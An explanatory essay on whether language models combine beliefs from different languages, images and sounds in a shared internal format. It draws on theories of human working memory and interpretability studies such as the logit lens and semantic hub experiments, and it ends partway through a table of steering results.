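# Whether Language Models Combine Beliefs in a Common Internal Format, and Whether Probes Can Read Them

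## What would it mean for a language model to combine beliefs from different sources?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. A chatbot produces its answers by repeating this step. Many current models also accept photographs, some accept sound, and most can work in several languages and in computer code. A model can therefore get the same fact from different sources, such as an English sentence, a Chinese sentence, a picture, or the text it was trained on.

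After taking in a fact, a language model may reach the same internal state whichever source the fact came from, which would let it combine information from several sources in one place. Or it may form separate states, each tied to a language, a picture or a particular wording, with its answer depending on whichever state has the most influence at the time. Which of these happens is an open question, and it matters for anyone trying to find out what a model takes to be true by measuring its internal state. A measurement that works on English sentences should also work on photographs if there is a single common state, but it may well fail on them if the states are separate.

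### How text and images pass through a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, which process a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) through a stack of layers. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, such as common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The model then looks up a vector for each token. From then on, each position in the text has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer takes as input and adds to. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

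A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for each position it computes how relevant that position and the earlier ones are, and adds a weighted mix of information from them to the stream. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It transforms what is already there, and it often supplies facts that the model learned in training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the two steps as a sum. If h_ℓ stands for the stream after layer ℓ, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

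h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream once attention has made its addition. The stream at a late layer is thus the original token vector plus everything that the layers have added since. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores fix the probabilities for the next token.

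Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input. This limits where a combined state could be. If a prompt opens with a caption and ends with a sentence in another language, no position before that sentence can reflect both.

A model's *weights* are the numbers in the matrices that carry out these steps. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The model's *activations* are the vectors it computes at a given layer and position while processing an input, so they change with the input.

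Before a language model can process an image, a separate network called the visual encoder divides the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that in most recent encoders the patches then exchange information through the encoder's own attention, so the resulting vectors reflect the overall scene as well as local detail. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the numbers for Google's Gemma 3. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 in all. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16, and a linear projection resizes the remaining 256 vectors to the width of the language model's stream. The image vectors and token vectors then form one sequence, which the same layers process. Developers commonly start from a language model that already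 works on text and train it further on pairs of images and text. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this procedure for a model built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

By the first layer, then, a photograph and a caption have the same outward shape, but this is little evidence that they share a format. Barez and colleagues describe the residual stream as a shared communication channel, and a shared channel can carry any number of formats, just as two pairs of people can use one telephone line for conversations in different languages. Only experiments can show whether the layers bring picture and caption into a common format.

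### Amodal and modality-like states

Psychologists have debated a similar question about people for decades, and the standard terms come from them. Kaup, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Modal and amodal cognition*, call a representation *modal* when it preserves some of the structure of what the person perceived. An *amodal* representation is an abstract description in a format that isn't tied to any particular sense. The meaning of "melody" relates to hearing and the meaning of "stain" to sight, but a person may store both in the same format. Perhaps their clearest example is the sense of time. In some theories, an internal clock counts pulses during an interval, whichever sense is involved, which lets people compare the length of a tone with the length of a flash of light.

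A modal representation can involve more than one sense. For example, someone's representation of a dog may link its smell to its bark. On the definition of Kaup and colleagues, it remains modal as long as no component of it combines the two in a form that is neither smell nor sound. Similarly, a model's activation is not amodal merely because it contains information from both a picture and a sentence. Kaup and colleagues also doubt that the distinction is a strict dichotomy. They place representations along two dimensions, one from analog to symbolic and the other from modality-specific to modality-general. The second dimension matters more for language models. A state is *amodal* here if its format is not tied to any one input or output channel, whether it resembles a sentence, a map or neither. It is *modality-like* if its format still depends on a channel.

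A text-only model receives everything as tokens, so in a narrow sense it has only one modality, and the question of combining beliefs across modalities doesn't arise. *What we mean when we say semantic* (Reilly, Shain and colleagues, 2024), a glossary that 52 scholars worked on, defines a modality more broadly as any discrete channel for transmitting or representing information, which includes print as well as vision. By that definition, a text-only model has many channels. Its inputs may be in English, Chinese or Python, and they may state a fact in a table or a sentence, in different wordings. A fact can also come from either the prompt or training.

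One contributor, Yanchao Bi, objected that the senses are clear-cut while the list of "representational" modalities has no obvious end, and would keep the word "modality" for the senses. The objection has some force for language models. If every turn of phrase counts as a channel, any trace of wording makes a state modality-like, and hardly anything could qualify as amodal. It is probably best to name the channel each time. A state that is the same for English and Chinese but differs between text and photographs, for example, is independent of language but not of text.

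Similarity across channels is weaker evidence of an amodal format than it looks. *The Temporal Evolution of Modality-Independent Representations of Conceptual Categories* (2022) found common patterns in brain responses to pictures and words, but notes that these patterns could still be visual. Both a picture of an animal and its name might call up the average shape of that animal, producing the same response in a visual format. The paper considers amodal representations the more likely explanation. A language model could present the same problem, with English in place of vision, if a photograph and a Chinese sentence both produced a state that amounts to an English word.

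### Stored and active beliefs

Philosophers mostly use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true, and they distinguish what a person believes from the words that express it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", which express the same proposition. The same entry describes Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then remembers it while watching a video about molluscs. Kai had the belief throughout, even when not thinking about it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a belief *occurrent* while the person is thinking about it and *standing* when they are not.

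We can make a similar distinction for language models. A *stored belief* is information in the weights that shapes the model's answers when something calls it up. For example, any model trained on ordinary web text would have a stored belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. An *active belief* is a belief-like state in the activations while the model processes a given input, such as a question about the Eiffel Tower. Models differ from Kai in how they take in new information. Kai read about the snails once and retained the fact. When a model receives a sentence in a prompt, it computes activations from the sentence, but its weights do not change. The sentence is therefore unavailable in the next conversation unless some other program saves it and supplies it again. So information from a prompt can only be active, whereas information from training can be stored and then become active. If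 a model ever combines the two, it must do so in its activations.

Here, "belief" provisionally means a state that represents something as true and guides behaviour. It is disputed whether any state of a language model is a belief in a fuller sense. According to Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, mainstream theories hold that a pattern of activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can be wrong. A state can meet all three conditions without representing its content *as true*, and so without being a belief even in the provisional sense. For example, a model continuing a novel may need to keep track of a character's false opinion about where the treasure lies.

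### Three claims and a tower

The claim that a language model combines beliefs from different sources can mean at least three things. The weakest version is that inputs with the same meaning produce similar activations whatever their source (*shared representation*). A stronger version is that the model combines information from several sources into one state (*integration*). The strongest adds that this combined state guides what the model does.

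Suppose a model receives three inputs, on separate occasions, about an invented tower for which it can have no stored beliefs: the English caption "The tower stands beside the old bridge", a Chinese sentence with the same meaning (塔在老桥旁边), and a photograph of the tower next to the bridge. If the three sets of activations resemble one another more than they resemble the activations for a tower beside a railway station, that is evidence of shared representation. It cannot be evidence of integration, because the model received each input separately. Even if the model received all three at once, they would agree completely, so a state copied from the caption alone would look the same as one built from all three.

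We can see integration only if each source contributes something the others don't. Suppose the caption stays the same, but the Chinese sentence now says that the old bridge is east of the cathedral (老桥在大教堂东边), and the photograph shows the tower and the cathedral on the same bank of the river. Together, but not individually, the three sources imply that a visitor at the cathedral should walk east to reach the tower and need not cross the river. A model might represent the three facts in a common format, with nearly identical activations for "old bridge", 老桥 and the part of the photograph that shows the bridge. It could still fail to connect them, and have no state anywhere that represents the tower as east of the cathedral.

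The three facts could even be in a single vector without being integrated. Millière and Buckner explain that attention works in small subspaces of the residual stream, which need not overlap. The vector at the last position might contain the caption's fact in one subspace and the Chinese sentence's fact in another, much as a modal representation of a dog can contain a smell and a bark. Changing the input would help distinguish this from integration. The Chinese sentence does not mention the tower, but if the model has integrated its sources, replacing 东 (east) with 西 (west) in that sentence should make the state that concerned the tower's position correspond to "west of the cathedral".

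Integration doesn't strictly require shared representation, since a late layer could in principle combine a picture and a sentence whose activations had nothing in common until then. Each successive claim implies more about belief, but a later claim need not depend on the earlier ones.

Even if the model computes the combined state, its later layers might not use it when the visitor asks for directions from the cathedral. They might produce the advice to cross the old bridge using only the caption and the common association between bridges and crossing them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates unused information with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it, but only the information about the streets affects where he walks. A correct answer from the model would not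 prove that it used the combined state, because with two directions and two banks, a guess is right one time in four. Better evidence would come from changing the activation to correspond to "west", without changing the prompt, and checking whether the directions change to west as well.

Much of the research on these claims relies on *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as the truth of a statement, from a model's activations. A successful probe is evidence that the information is present, as Barez and colleagues stress, but the model could still store it in a different format for each source, leave it uncombined, or not use it in the answer.

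## What do theories of human working memory say about amodal thought?

People also take in facts through several channels and sometimes have to combine them. A visitor who reads that the tower is beside the old bridge, and sees on a map that the bridge is east of the cathedral, must keep both facts in mind long enough to connect them. Psychologists call the capacity to do this *working memory*. *A Philosophical Examination of Working Memory* (Beninger, 2019) characterises it by its function, which is to maintain and manipulate a small amount of information despite distractions. Theorists disagree about the format of this information. Some hold that the visitor can consciously think that the tower is east of the cathedral only by picturing it or saying it silently, while others hold that the thought can be amodal.

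### Separate stores for speech and vision

Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed the best-known model of working memory in 1974. They divided it into a *phonological loop*, which holds speech-based information, a *visuospatial sketchpad*, which holds visual and spatial information, and a *central executive*, which directs attention and coordinates the two stores. Part of the evidence comes from asking people to do two things at once. Repeating words aloud interferes more with remembering words than with remembering a layout, while tracking a moving target interferes more with remembering the layout. This suggests that people don't keep everything in one store and one format.

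People make more mistakes recalling a list of printed letters if the letters sound alike, such as B, V and G. The effect disappears if they repeat an irrelevant word while reading, presumably because they can no longer say the letters to themselves. So people seem to convert print into something like speech. A mental state can therefore resemble one modality even when the information arrived through another, and a printed word and a spoken word may produce the same state because both are converted into a speech-like form, not because the state is amodal.

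The original model had no obvious place to combine the sentence about the tower with the map. It also didn't explain why people can repeat only about five unrelated words, but fifteen or so if the words form a sentence. Knowledge of grammar and meaning from long-term memory must help. In 2000 Baddeley added an *episodic buffer*, a store of limited capacity that combines information from the loop, the sketchpad and long-term memory into a single episode. This proposal was about integration and doesn't settle whether thought is amodal. Baddeley described the buffer's code as multimodal, which could mean that it links a sound to an image and keeps each in its own format.

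### The global workspace

Bernard Baars started from a related problem in 1988. The brain has many specialised processors, for tasks such as recognising faces or keeping one's balance, which work quickly and in parallel but have little access to one another's results. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on a possible workspace in a language model (the J-space), summarise the theory that they and others have built on his idea. Many pieces of information compete to enter the *global workspace*, which has limited capacity. When one wins, the workspace *broadcasts* it to all the processors at once, so that the person can report it, remember it or reason with it. In this theory, being conscious of something just is having it in the workspace.

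Some of the main evidence comes from showing people images at the threshold of visibility. An image they don't notice produces a brief wave of activity in specialised circuits. When they do notice it, activity rises suddenly after about 250 milliseconds and spreads across much of the brain, which Dehaene and Naccache call *ignition*. The same image can produce either response on different occasions, and intermediate responses are rare. Other evidence suggests that capacity is limited. People concentrating on one thing can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit, and one task can delay the perception of another stimulus by hundreds of milliseconds.

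None of this determines the format of what the workspace broadcasts. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the human workspace evolved a "quasi-symbolic language of thought", which allows people to build the complex structures of language, mathematics and music. The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts the same theory of broadcasting but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about format.

### Carruthers's argument for a sensory workspace

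Carruthers (2015), in *The Centered Mind*, argues that conscious thought always depends on sensory images of some kind, including the sounds of inner speech. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. The brain makes information conscious, in the sense of available for report and reasoning, by broadcasting it globally.
2. It can broadcast only information that attention selects.
3. Attention acts on mid-level sensory areas, which process such things as colour, shape and motion. It does not act directly on areas that represent abstract concepts or intentions.
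4. Working memory uses the same attention network as perception, but applies it to representations that the brain maintains or produces without a stimulus.
5. So everything in working memory has a sensory component.
6. Conscious reasoning takes place in working memory, so it has a sensory component as well.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 are empirical claims, and the conclusion about format depends mainly on step 3. Step 1 is partly a proposal about what consciousness is, although evidence such as ignition supports it. Step 6 is an empirical assumption that Carruthers shares with many psychologists.

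In *Attention conscious experience and working memory*, a blog post about the book, Carruthers (2015) gives two findings in support of step 4. He writes that whenever researchers have scanned people doing working-memory tasks, they have found activity related to the content in at least one sensory area. He also reports that disrupting these areas with a magnetic pulse (transcranial magnetic stimulation, or TMS) while people are holding the information in mind makes them perform worse. If an amodal workspace existed, he adds, people could do many of these tasks by keeping only words, numbers or concepts active. *The Role of Prefrontal Cortex in Working Memory*, a 2015 review, supports a similar view, in which sensory neurons hold the information and prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, directs attention to it.

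For step 3, Carruthers relies on an absence of evidence. He knows of no attention network that boosts and suppresses activity in prefrontal cortex or in the anterior and medial temporal lobe, where the brain may represent concepts. He concedes that this alone does not prove that no such network exists. The boundary of "mid-level" is also somewhat unclear. In a reply to a reader of the post, he includes V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but Beninger quotes an earlier paper in which Carruthers excluded it.

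In *The sensory-based theory of conscious thinking*, Carruthers argues that amodal concepts exist but can enter working memory only when the brain binds them into an image. For example, a person imagines a palm tree on a golden beach rather than just colours and shapes. Inner speech works similarly. The brain prepares to say a sentence, suppresses the movements, and predicts how the sentence would sound. The visitor could therefore picture the tower east of the cathedral, or hear an inner voice say that it is there.

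On this account, though, neither the picture nor the sentence is the visitor's belief. Amodal beliefs, goals and decisions never enter the conscious stream, but they influence which sentences a person rehearses and where attention goes. This claim is partly empirical and partly about how to use the word "belief". If an image with the right concepts attached to it guides the visitor's reasoning just as a belief would, someone could reasonably call it an active belief.

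In *Why all conscious thinking is sensory based* (2015), Carruthers argues that people think even about mathematics or God in a format inherited from the senses because evolution adapted an existing system to planning and abstract thought instead of building another. That system is the attention networks, which evolved to select what an animal perceives and are similar across mammals and partly similar in birds. He compares asking why people think this way to asking why humans have never grown a third arm. He observes that designers of artificial intelligence, who face no such constraint, have used amodal representations. So even if he is right about people, his explanation gives no reason to expect a sensory workspace in a machine.

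### Evidence for attention and memory outside the senses

Beninger disputes step 3 with two brain-imaging studies. In the first, Lau and colleagues (2004) asked people to press a button whenever they liked while watching a light move round a clock face. Sometimes the participants reported when they had felt the intention to move, and sometimes when they had moved. Attending to the intention increased activity in the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), a part of the frontal cortex well outside the mid-level sensory areas. In the second, Ester and colleagues (2016) showed people a flickering striped pattern and asked them to attend to its orientation or its brightness. Attending to orientation strengthened the representation of orientation in frontal and parietal areas.

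These results count against the claim that attention has effects only in sensory areas, but they don't establish that amodal working memory exists. As Beninger acknowledges, orientation is still a visual property. The frontal and parietal areas in the second study also help control attention, so they may represent the orientation in order to direct attention to it. In the first study, the pre-SMA activity rose and fell with activity in a prefrontal area that could be the source of the attention signal, but this was only a correlation.

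The evidence about memory itself is more direct. Nieder (2012) trained monkeys to remember a number from one to four, presented as a series of tones or dots. After a delay, they judged whether a new display had the same number of dots, and were right about 90 percent of the time. During the delay, some prefrontal neurons responded most strongly to a particular number, whether the monkeys had heard it or seen it. Vergara and colleagues (2016) found something similar for frequency. Their monkeys heard or felt a pulse of between 8 and 32 cycles per second, waited three seconds, and judged whether a second pulse was faster. Among 205 neurons in the pre-supplementary motor area, a significant portion fired during the delay at a rate that depended on the pulse's frequency, and the rate was the same for sound and touch.

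Both experiments are good evidence of a shared representation. A number that a neuron represents in the same way for tones and dots is hard to assign to either sense, whereas a shared response to a picture and a word might turn out to be visual. In the second experiment, the monkeys could not have been preparing an answer during the delay, because the answer depended on a pulse they had not yet received. However, the recordings do not show that the monkeys used this activity to decide. Carruthers could reply that frontal neurons only help to coordinate a memory held in sensory areas. Beninger considers that reply ad hoc, since attention affects the pre-SMA, and points out that the global workspace theory places many of the broadcasting neurons in prefrontal cortex.

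A human study seems to fit Beninger's view even better. Lee and colleagues (2013) showed people pictures of objects such as clocks and motorcycles. In one condition, people had to remember the picture in enough detail to recognise a fragment of it. In the other, they had to remember only what kind of object it was. Information about the object appeared only in visual cortex in the first condition and only in prefrontal cortex in the second. On Carruthers's theory, we would expect sensory activity in both. But failing to find a pattern in a brain scan is weak evidence that the information is absent, especially if the brain can hold information briefly without sustained activity.

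Beninger also discusses aphantasia, a condition in which people report having no visual images. In a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2018), one person with aphantasia remembered a shape for four seconds and then judged whether a dot fell inside its outline. This person was correct 87 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for other participants, and may have relied on a spatial code instead of an image. In *The sensory-based theory of conscious thinking*, Carruthers responds to an aphantasic reader who asked about thinking of dragons without picturing them. He replies that a vague sensory representation may be enough to carry the concept, and that people may fail to report one because it seems irrelevant. This is possible, but an unreported image would have to be quite precise, rather than vague, to explain 87 percent accuracy on the dot task.

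Beninger concludes that working memory can use many areas of the brain, depending on the task. On this *multi-level* view, people would keep fine visual detail in sensory areas and more abstract information, such as a number or category, further forward. Carruthers has two objections. The first is that if beliefs could enter working memory, people should know their own beliefs easily, whereas they often seem to infer them from their behaviour. After writing an essay against their own opinion, people tend to report an opinion closer to the essay. In another study, people who nodded while listening to a broadcast agreed with it more than people who shook their heads. Beninger, following the philosopher Georges Rey, responds that people may sometimes rely on such cues and at other times have direct access to what they believe. The experiments do not rule this out, although neither author can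 explain when people would do one or the other.

The second objection concerns *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems. Carruthers argues in *Working memory and fluid g* that if people reasoned in an amodal workspace, tests of that workspace should predict fluid intelligence better than tests of purely sensory memory. But he reports that the sensory tests predict it at least as well. Working memory and a general ability to discriminate colours, pitches and weights both overlap with fluid intelligence at 0.6 to 0.9, and he concludes that this leaves nothing for an amodal workspace to explain.

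This seems premature. Beninger treats the figures for working memory as correlations, and the variance that two measures share is the square of their correlation. A correlation of 0.6 means that they share 36 percent of their variance, and one of 0.9 means 81 percent, so much of the variance may not be shared. Beninger also questions whether the tests are purely sensory. In one test, people remember the positions of coloured squares in a grid, which they could do with something like coordinates. If sensory and amodal memory depend on the same ability to control attention, both should predict intelligence about equally well.

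### Do sensory areas supply the content?

Even if Carruthers were right about attention, his conclusion might not follow. In *Being in the Workspace, from a Neural Point of View*, Wu replies to an earlier version of the argument, in Carruthers's *On central cognition* (2014). Wu grants, for the sake of argument, that attention signals go first to mid-level sensory areas. The signals could then pass through these to the areas that represent concepts, which could supply the information for reasoning. The sensory areas would be active in and necessary for every working-memory task, but only as a route for selecting the right concepts.

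This is probably the most serious problem for the argument, because the main evidence fits both accounts. Under either one, scans would show sensory activity and TMS would disrupt performance, since blocking the route would prevent the concepts from becoming active. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need to change what a sensory area represents, not just impair it, and see whether people's reasoning changes to match.

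Wu also asks what it means to bind a concept into an image. On one natural reading, the brain activates a concept and an image together and passes both to reasoning processes. But then the concept is directly available to reasoning, which Carruthers denies. When Beninger asked him a similar question in the comments on the blog post, Carruthers answered that nobody yet has a full theory of binding. He suggested that neurons representing the concept might fire in synchrony with those representing the image, after the brain has worked out which concept fits. That could explain how the concept and image are bound, but not why the concept couldn't enter working memory without the image.

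Wu thinks that neuroscience has not yet settled the question. To settle it, researchers would have to find out where the brain represents amodal concepts, whether those areas have the right connections, whether they supply information to working memory, and whether they can do so without a sensory representation also contributing information. The last question is the hardest for either side to answer with existing methods. The workspace also may not have a fixed location. Wu quotes Sergent and Dehaene, who wrote in 2004 that its boundaries change as the brain recruits different circuits. If so, a belief could enter the workspace without moving, because the circuit that represents it could join the active network.

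### A language of thought

The hypothesis of a *language of thought*, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor developed in the 1970s, is about format more than location. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, identify six properties that such a format would have:

- it has separate parts;
- a part can keep its identity in different roles, as "Ann" does in "Ann saw Bo" and "Bo saw Ann";
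- it applies predicates to arguments, as a sentence does;
- it has logical operators such as "not" and "or";
- many kinds of inference can use it;
- its content is abstract, not tied to the details of perception.

They argue that these properties tend to occur together in perception, in the reasoning of infants and animals, and in the quick, intuitive judgements of adults. They also accept that the mind contains other formats, including images.

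Carruthers could accept nearly all of this. He believes in amodal concepts and attitudes, and much of the evidence concerns automatic processes, which he could place outside the workspace. He disagrees more sharply with Quilty-Dunn and colleagues over *object files*, the temporary records that the visual system keeps of objects as they move. Carruthers holds that concepts become conscious as parts of object files with sensory components, while Quilty-Dunn and colleagues count object perception among their evidence for a language of thought. They cite Gordon and Irwin (2000), who found that people recognise a picture of a fish faster if the word "fish" appeared earlier in the same moving frame. Apparently the file for that frame stored something more abstract than the shape of the letters. This suggests that the sensory part of an object file need not carry much of its content, though it doesn't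 show that a file could reach working memory with no sensory part.

Fodor doubted that the language of thought hypothesis would explain how people combine information. Schneider's *The Central System as a Computational Engine* describes what Fodor called the *central system*, which handles conscious deliberation, planning and the integration of information from the senses. This system can draw on anything the person knows, and Fodor thought that computations over sentence-like symbols could not account for this. Schneider finds his pessimism odd because Fodor was the hypothesis's leading defender. Fodor's doubt does show that a theory can propose an amodal format without successfully explaining how information is integrated.

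### Hubs and perceptual symbols

Theories of *semantic memory*, the long-term store of general knowledge, also bear on what could enter the workspace. In 2007, Patterson, Nestor and Rogers defended the *hub-and-spoke* account, in which separate brain areas (the spokes) store how a thing looks, sounds and moves, and its name. A hub in the anterior temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain near the front, connects these areas and represents the concept in an amodal form.

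The main evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease that damages the anterior temporal lobes. Patients gradually lose their knowledge of concepts in every modality. Someone who can no longer name a picture of a duck may also fail to match the picture to a quack. Patients tend to lose a concept's distinctive features before the features typical of its category, so someone who has just seen a drawing of a duck may redraw it from memory with four legs. In healthy people, Pobric and colleagues (2007) found that transcranial magnetic stimulation of the anterior temporal lobe slowed judgements about which words have similar meanings, but not equally difficult judgements about numbers.

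We would expect a loss across channels if the hub stored amodal concepts, but damage to a hub that only connected the spokes could have a similar effect. The tendency to keep what is typical favours a store, in which a duck's representation is close to those of other animals. The account is compatible with Carruthers's, because the anterior temporal cortex is one of the areas he thinks attention cannot directly reach. People might store knowledge about ducks in an amodal hub and still need an image or a word to think about ducks consciously.

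Lawrence Barsalou rejected even the amodal store in 1999. He proposed that concepts consist of *perceptual symbols*, which are partial records the brain keeps of perceiving and acting, and that people think about an absent thing by partly re-enacting those experiences. Zwaan, Stanfield and Yaxley (2002) tested a consequence of this view. People read a sentence that placed an eagle in the sky or in its nest but did not mention its wings. Those who had read about the sky then recognised a picture of an eagle faster if its wings were outstretched, while those who had read about the nest were faster if its wings were folded.

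People seem to call up visual detail when they read, but this may be because activity spreads from an amodal concept to the visual system, rather than because the detail is part of the concept. Reaction times cannot easily separate these possibilities. Barsalou's theory has even more trouble explaining abstract concepts. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, reports a consensus that modal and amodal representations both play central roles, with the evidence in areas such as mathematics strongly favouring amodal ones. He adds that even Barsalou allows that artificial systems might have amodal concepts.

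### Memories without sustained activity

Most of these theories assume that some neurons stay active while a person keeps something in mind. *Activity-silent* accounts hold that people can also retain information for seconds through temporary changes to synapses, the connections between neurons. *Short-Term Memory Trace in Rapidly Adapting Synapses of Inferior Temporal Cortex* (2008) proposes this for TE, a high-level visual area. Such a memory could be entirely sensory and still leave little activity for a scanner to detect.

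In a typical experiment, people remember two items, and a cue shows which one they will need first. *Attention, working memory, and phenomenal experience of WM content* describes a study in which researchers could decode the attended item from activity in visual cortex but not the unattended one. People can still recall the unattended item when a second cue points to it, so synapses may plausibly have stored it in the meantime. Rose and colleagues (2016) found that a TMS pulse briefly made such an item decodable again, as long as people might still need it. However, Christophel and colleagues (2018) found traces of unattended items in parietal and frontal activity, so some memories that seem to involve no sustained activity may just have weak activity, or activity in areas that earlier researchers did not examine closely.

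Beninger takes such findings to show that working memory can hold items outside the focus of attention, which would contradict Carruthers's claim that its contents are always attended and broadcast. Carruthers could answer that an unattended item has left working memory but remains easy to retrieve. A study by Trübutschek and colleagues (2017) raises the same difficulty. When participants reported not having seen a square, they still located it in 22 percent of trials after a delay of up to four seconds, compared with 5 percent expected from guessing. Whether this is working memory depends on whether people can manipulate information they are not conscious of. In a later experiment, participants did better than chance at reporting the square's position after an imagined rotation of 120 degrees, but they may have consciously guessed the original position and then rotated the guess.

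Few of these theorists wrote directly about belief, so parts of the right-hand column below are inferences about where beliefs would be, based on what the theories imply about long-term memory.

| Theory | Format of the workspace | Where beliefs are held |
|---|---|---|
| Baddeley's model | Speech-based and visuospatial, with a multimodal buffer | In long-term memory, which supplies information to the buffer |
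| Global workspace theory | Not fixed by the theory; Dehaene and Naccache suggest a quasi-symbolic format in humans | Outside the workspace until the brain broadcasts them |
| Carruthers's sensory-based account | Images and inner speech, with amodal concepts bound into them | Always outside the workspace, in an amodal format |
| Beninger's multi-level view | Sensory or amodal, depending on the task | In long-term memory, but able to enter working memory directly |
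| Language of thought | Sentence-like and abstract, at least for some thoughts; images may coexist with them | In sentence-like structures, including some that work automatically |
| Hub-and-spoke account | No direct prediction | General knowledge in an amodal hub and modality-specific spokes |
| Perceptual symbols | Partial re-enactments of perception and action | In stored records of perception and action |
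| Activity-silent memory | No particular format; some contents have no sustained activity | Recent information in temporary synaptic changes, lasting beliefs in more permanent ones |

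## Do languages, images and sounds share representations inside a model?

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed a counterpart for language models to the hub-and-spoke theory of human memory. Under this hypothesis, a model's early layers convert different kinds of input, such as Chinese sentences, computer code and photographs, into one shared representation space. The middle layers then work in this space, and the last layers convert the result into the kind of output the context requires.

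The claim that languages, images and sounds share representations is mainly about similarity, which is weaker than a claim that the model integrates them. The evidence for similarity is good for languages and more mixed for images. Models also often recall a fact in one language but not in another, which would be surprising if everything they knew were in a single hub.

### Measuring similarity

Researchers commonly compare two activations by the cosine of the angle between them. For activations a and b,

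cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Unrelated inputs can also have a high cosine, so Wu and colleagues use a relative test. They check whether an English sentence is closer to its Chinese translation than to an unrelated Chinese sentence.

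*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) instead finds the five sentences closest to a given sentence in one language, does the same for its translation, and counts how many neighbours the two have in common. The overlap between English and other languages was greatest in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Aya Expanse-8B. Two languages could score well on this measure while occupying different regions of the activation space, because it compares only which sentences are close together within each language.

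Another method, the *logit lens*, applies the model's final matrix to an activation from an earlier layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

A model might have similar activations for two inputs without using the similarity. Researchers can test whether it does by taking a vector from one language or modality, inserting it while the model processes another, and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

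### English words in the middle layers

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama-2, a family of Meta models trained on text that was about 90 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese. They wrote prompts with one obvious next word. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and ended with "fleur", so the next token should be 花 (flower). All 139 Chinese words in the experiment were single tokens, as were their English equivalents.

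In the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers, the logit lens gave nearly equal probabilities to all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. From layer 41 to 70, it gave the English word a higher probability than the Chinese word, which overtook it only in the last ten layers. The order was the same when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English tokens rose together.

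Wendler and colleagues describe Llama-2's middle layers as a "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages, which is a more cautious interpretation than saying the model translates everything into English. They measured how much of each activation lay in the directions that output tokens occupy, a quantity they call *token energy*. Until layer 70, it was only about 20 percent of the value for a typical token. Much of the activation was therefore irrelevant to choosing the next word at those layers, even while English words were more probable than words in the target language. That part could represent the context or the target language, among other things.

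### Tests of the semantic hub

Wu and colleagues looked for shared representations in ordinary text and in other types of input. Across 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, translations had more similar activations than unrelated sentences did, especially in the middle layers. This was true of Llama-2 and Llama-3, which were trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix.

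The logit lens gave different results for these models. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text from Wikipedia, its activations from about layer 17 until layer 31, near the end of the model, were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. In Baichuan-2, English text produced activations closer to Chinese. In BLOOM's middle layers, no language was clearly closest, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. BLOOM still had similar activations for translations, so a shared representation apparently doesn't have to resemble the words of any one language.

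Some of the tests control for wording. The activations for "5+3" were closer to those for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value, although they have no number in common. In another test, the researchers paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a logical notation for who sold what to whom. The sentences' activations were closer to those for the matching notation than to those for notation with the names swapped, though BLOOM did little better than chance.

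For images, the researchers used 1,000 captioned photographs and two models, LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B. For sounds, they used 1,000 clips with labels such as "duck quacking" and a model called SALMONN. In both cases, the representation of an image or sound was closer to that of its matching text than to that of other text. LLaVA and Chameleon were not directly trained to represent images and their captions similarly. The researchers also showed LLaVA images of a single colour. In the best layers, the token nearest to an image patch was the name of its colour only a little over 20 percent of the time, though this is far above chance given the size of the vocabulary.

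They then used English words to change how the models processed other inputs:

| Input | Vector from English | Predicted change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish or Chinese text, in Llama-3 | Difference between "Good" and "Bad" | More positive or negative continuation | About as effective as using words in the text's own language |
| 846 sums such as 4=1+3, in Llama-2 and Llama-3 | Difference between two number words | A number one smaller, followed by "+1" | Over 90% at the best strength |
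| 159 uses of the Python function range(end), in Llama-2 | "start" minus "end" | range(0, end) instead | Up to 67% |
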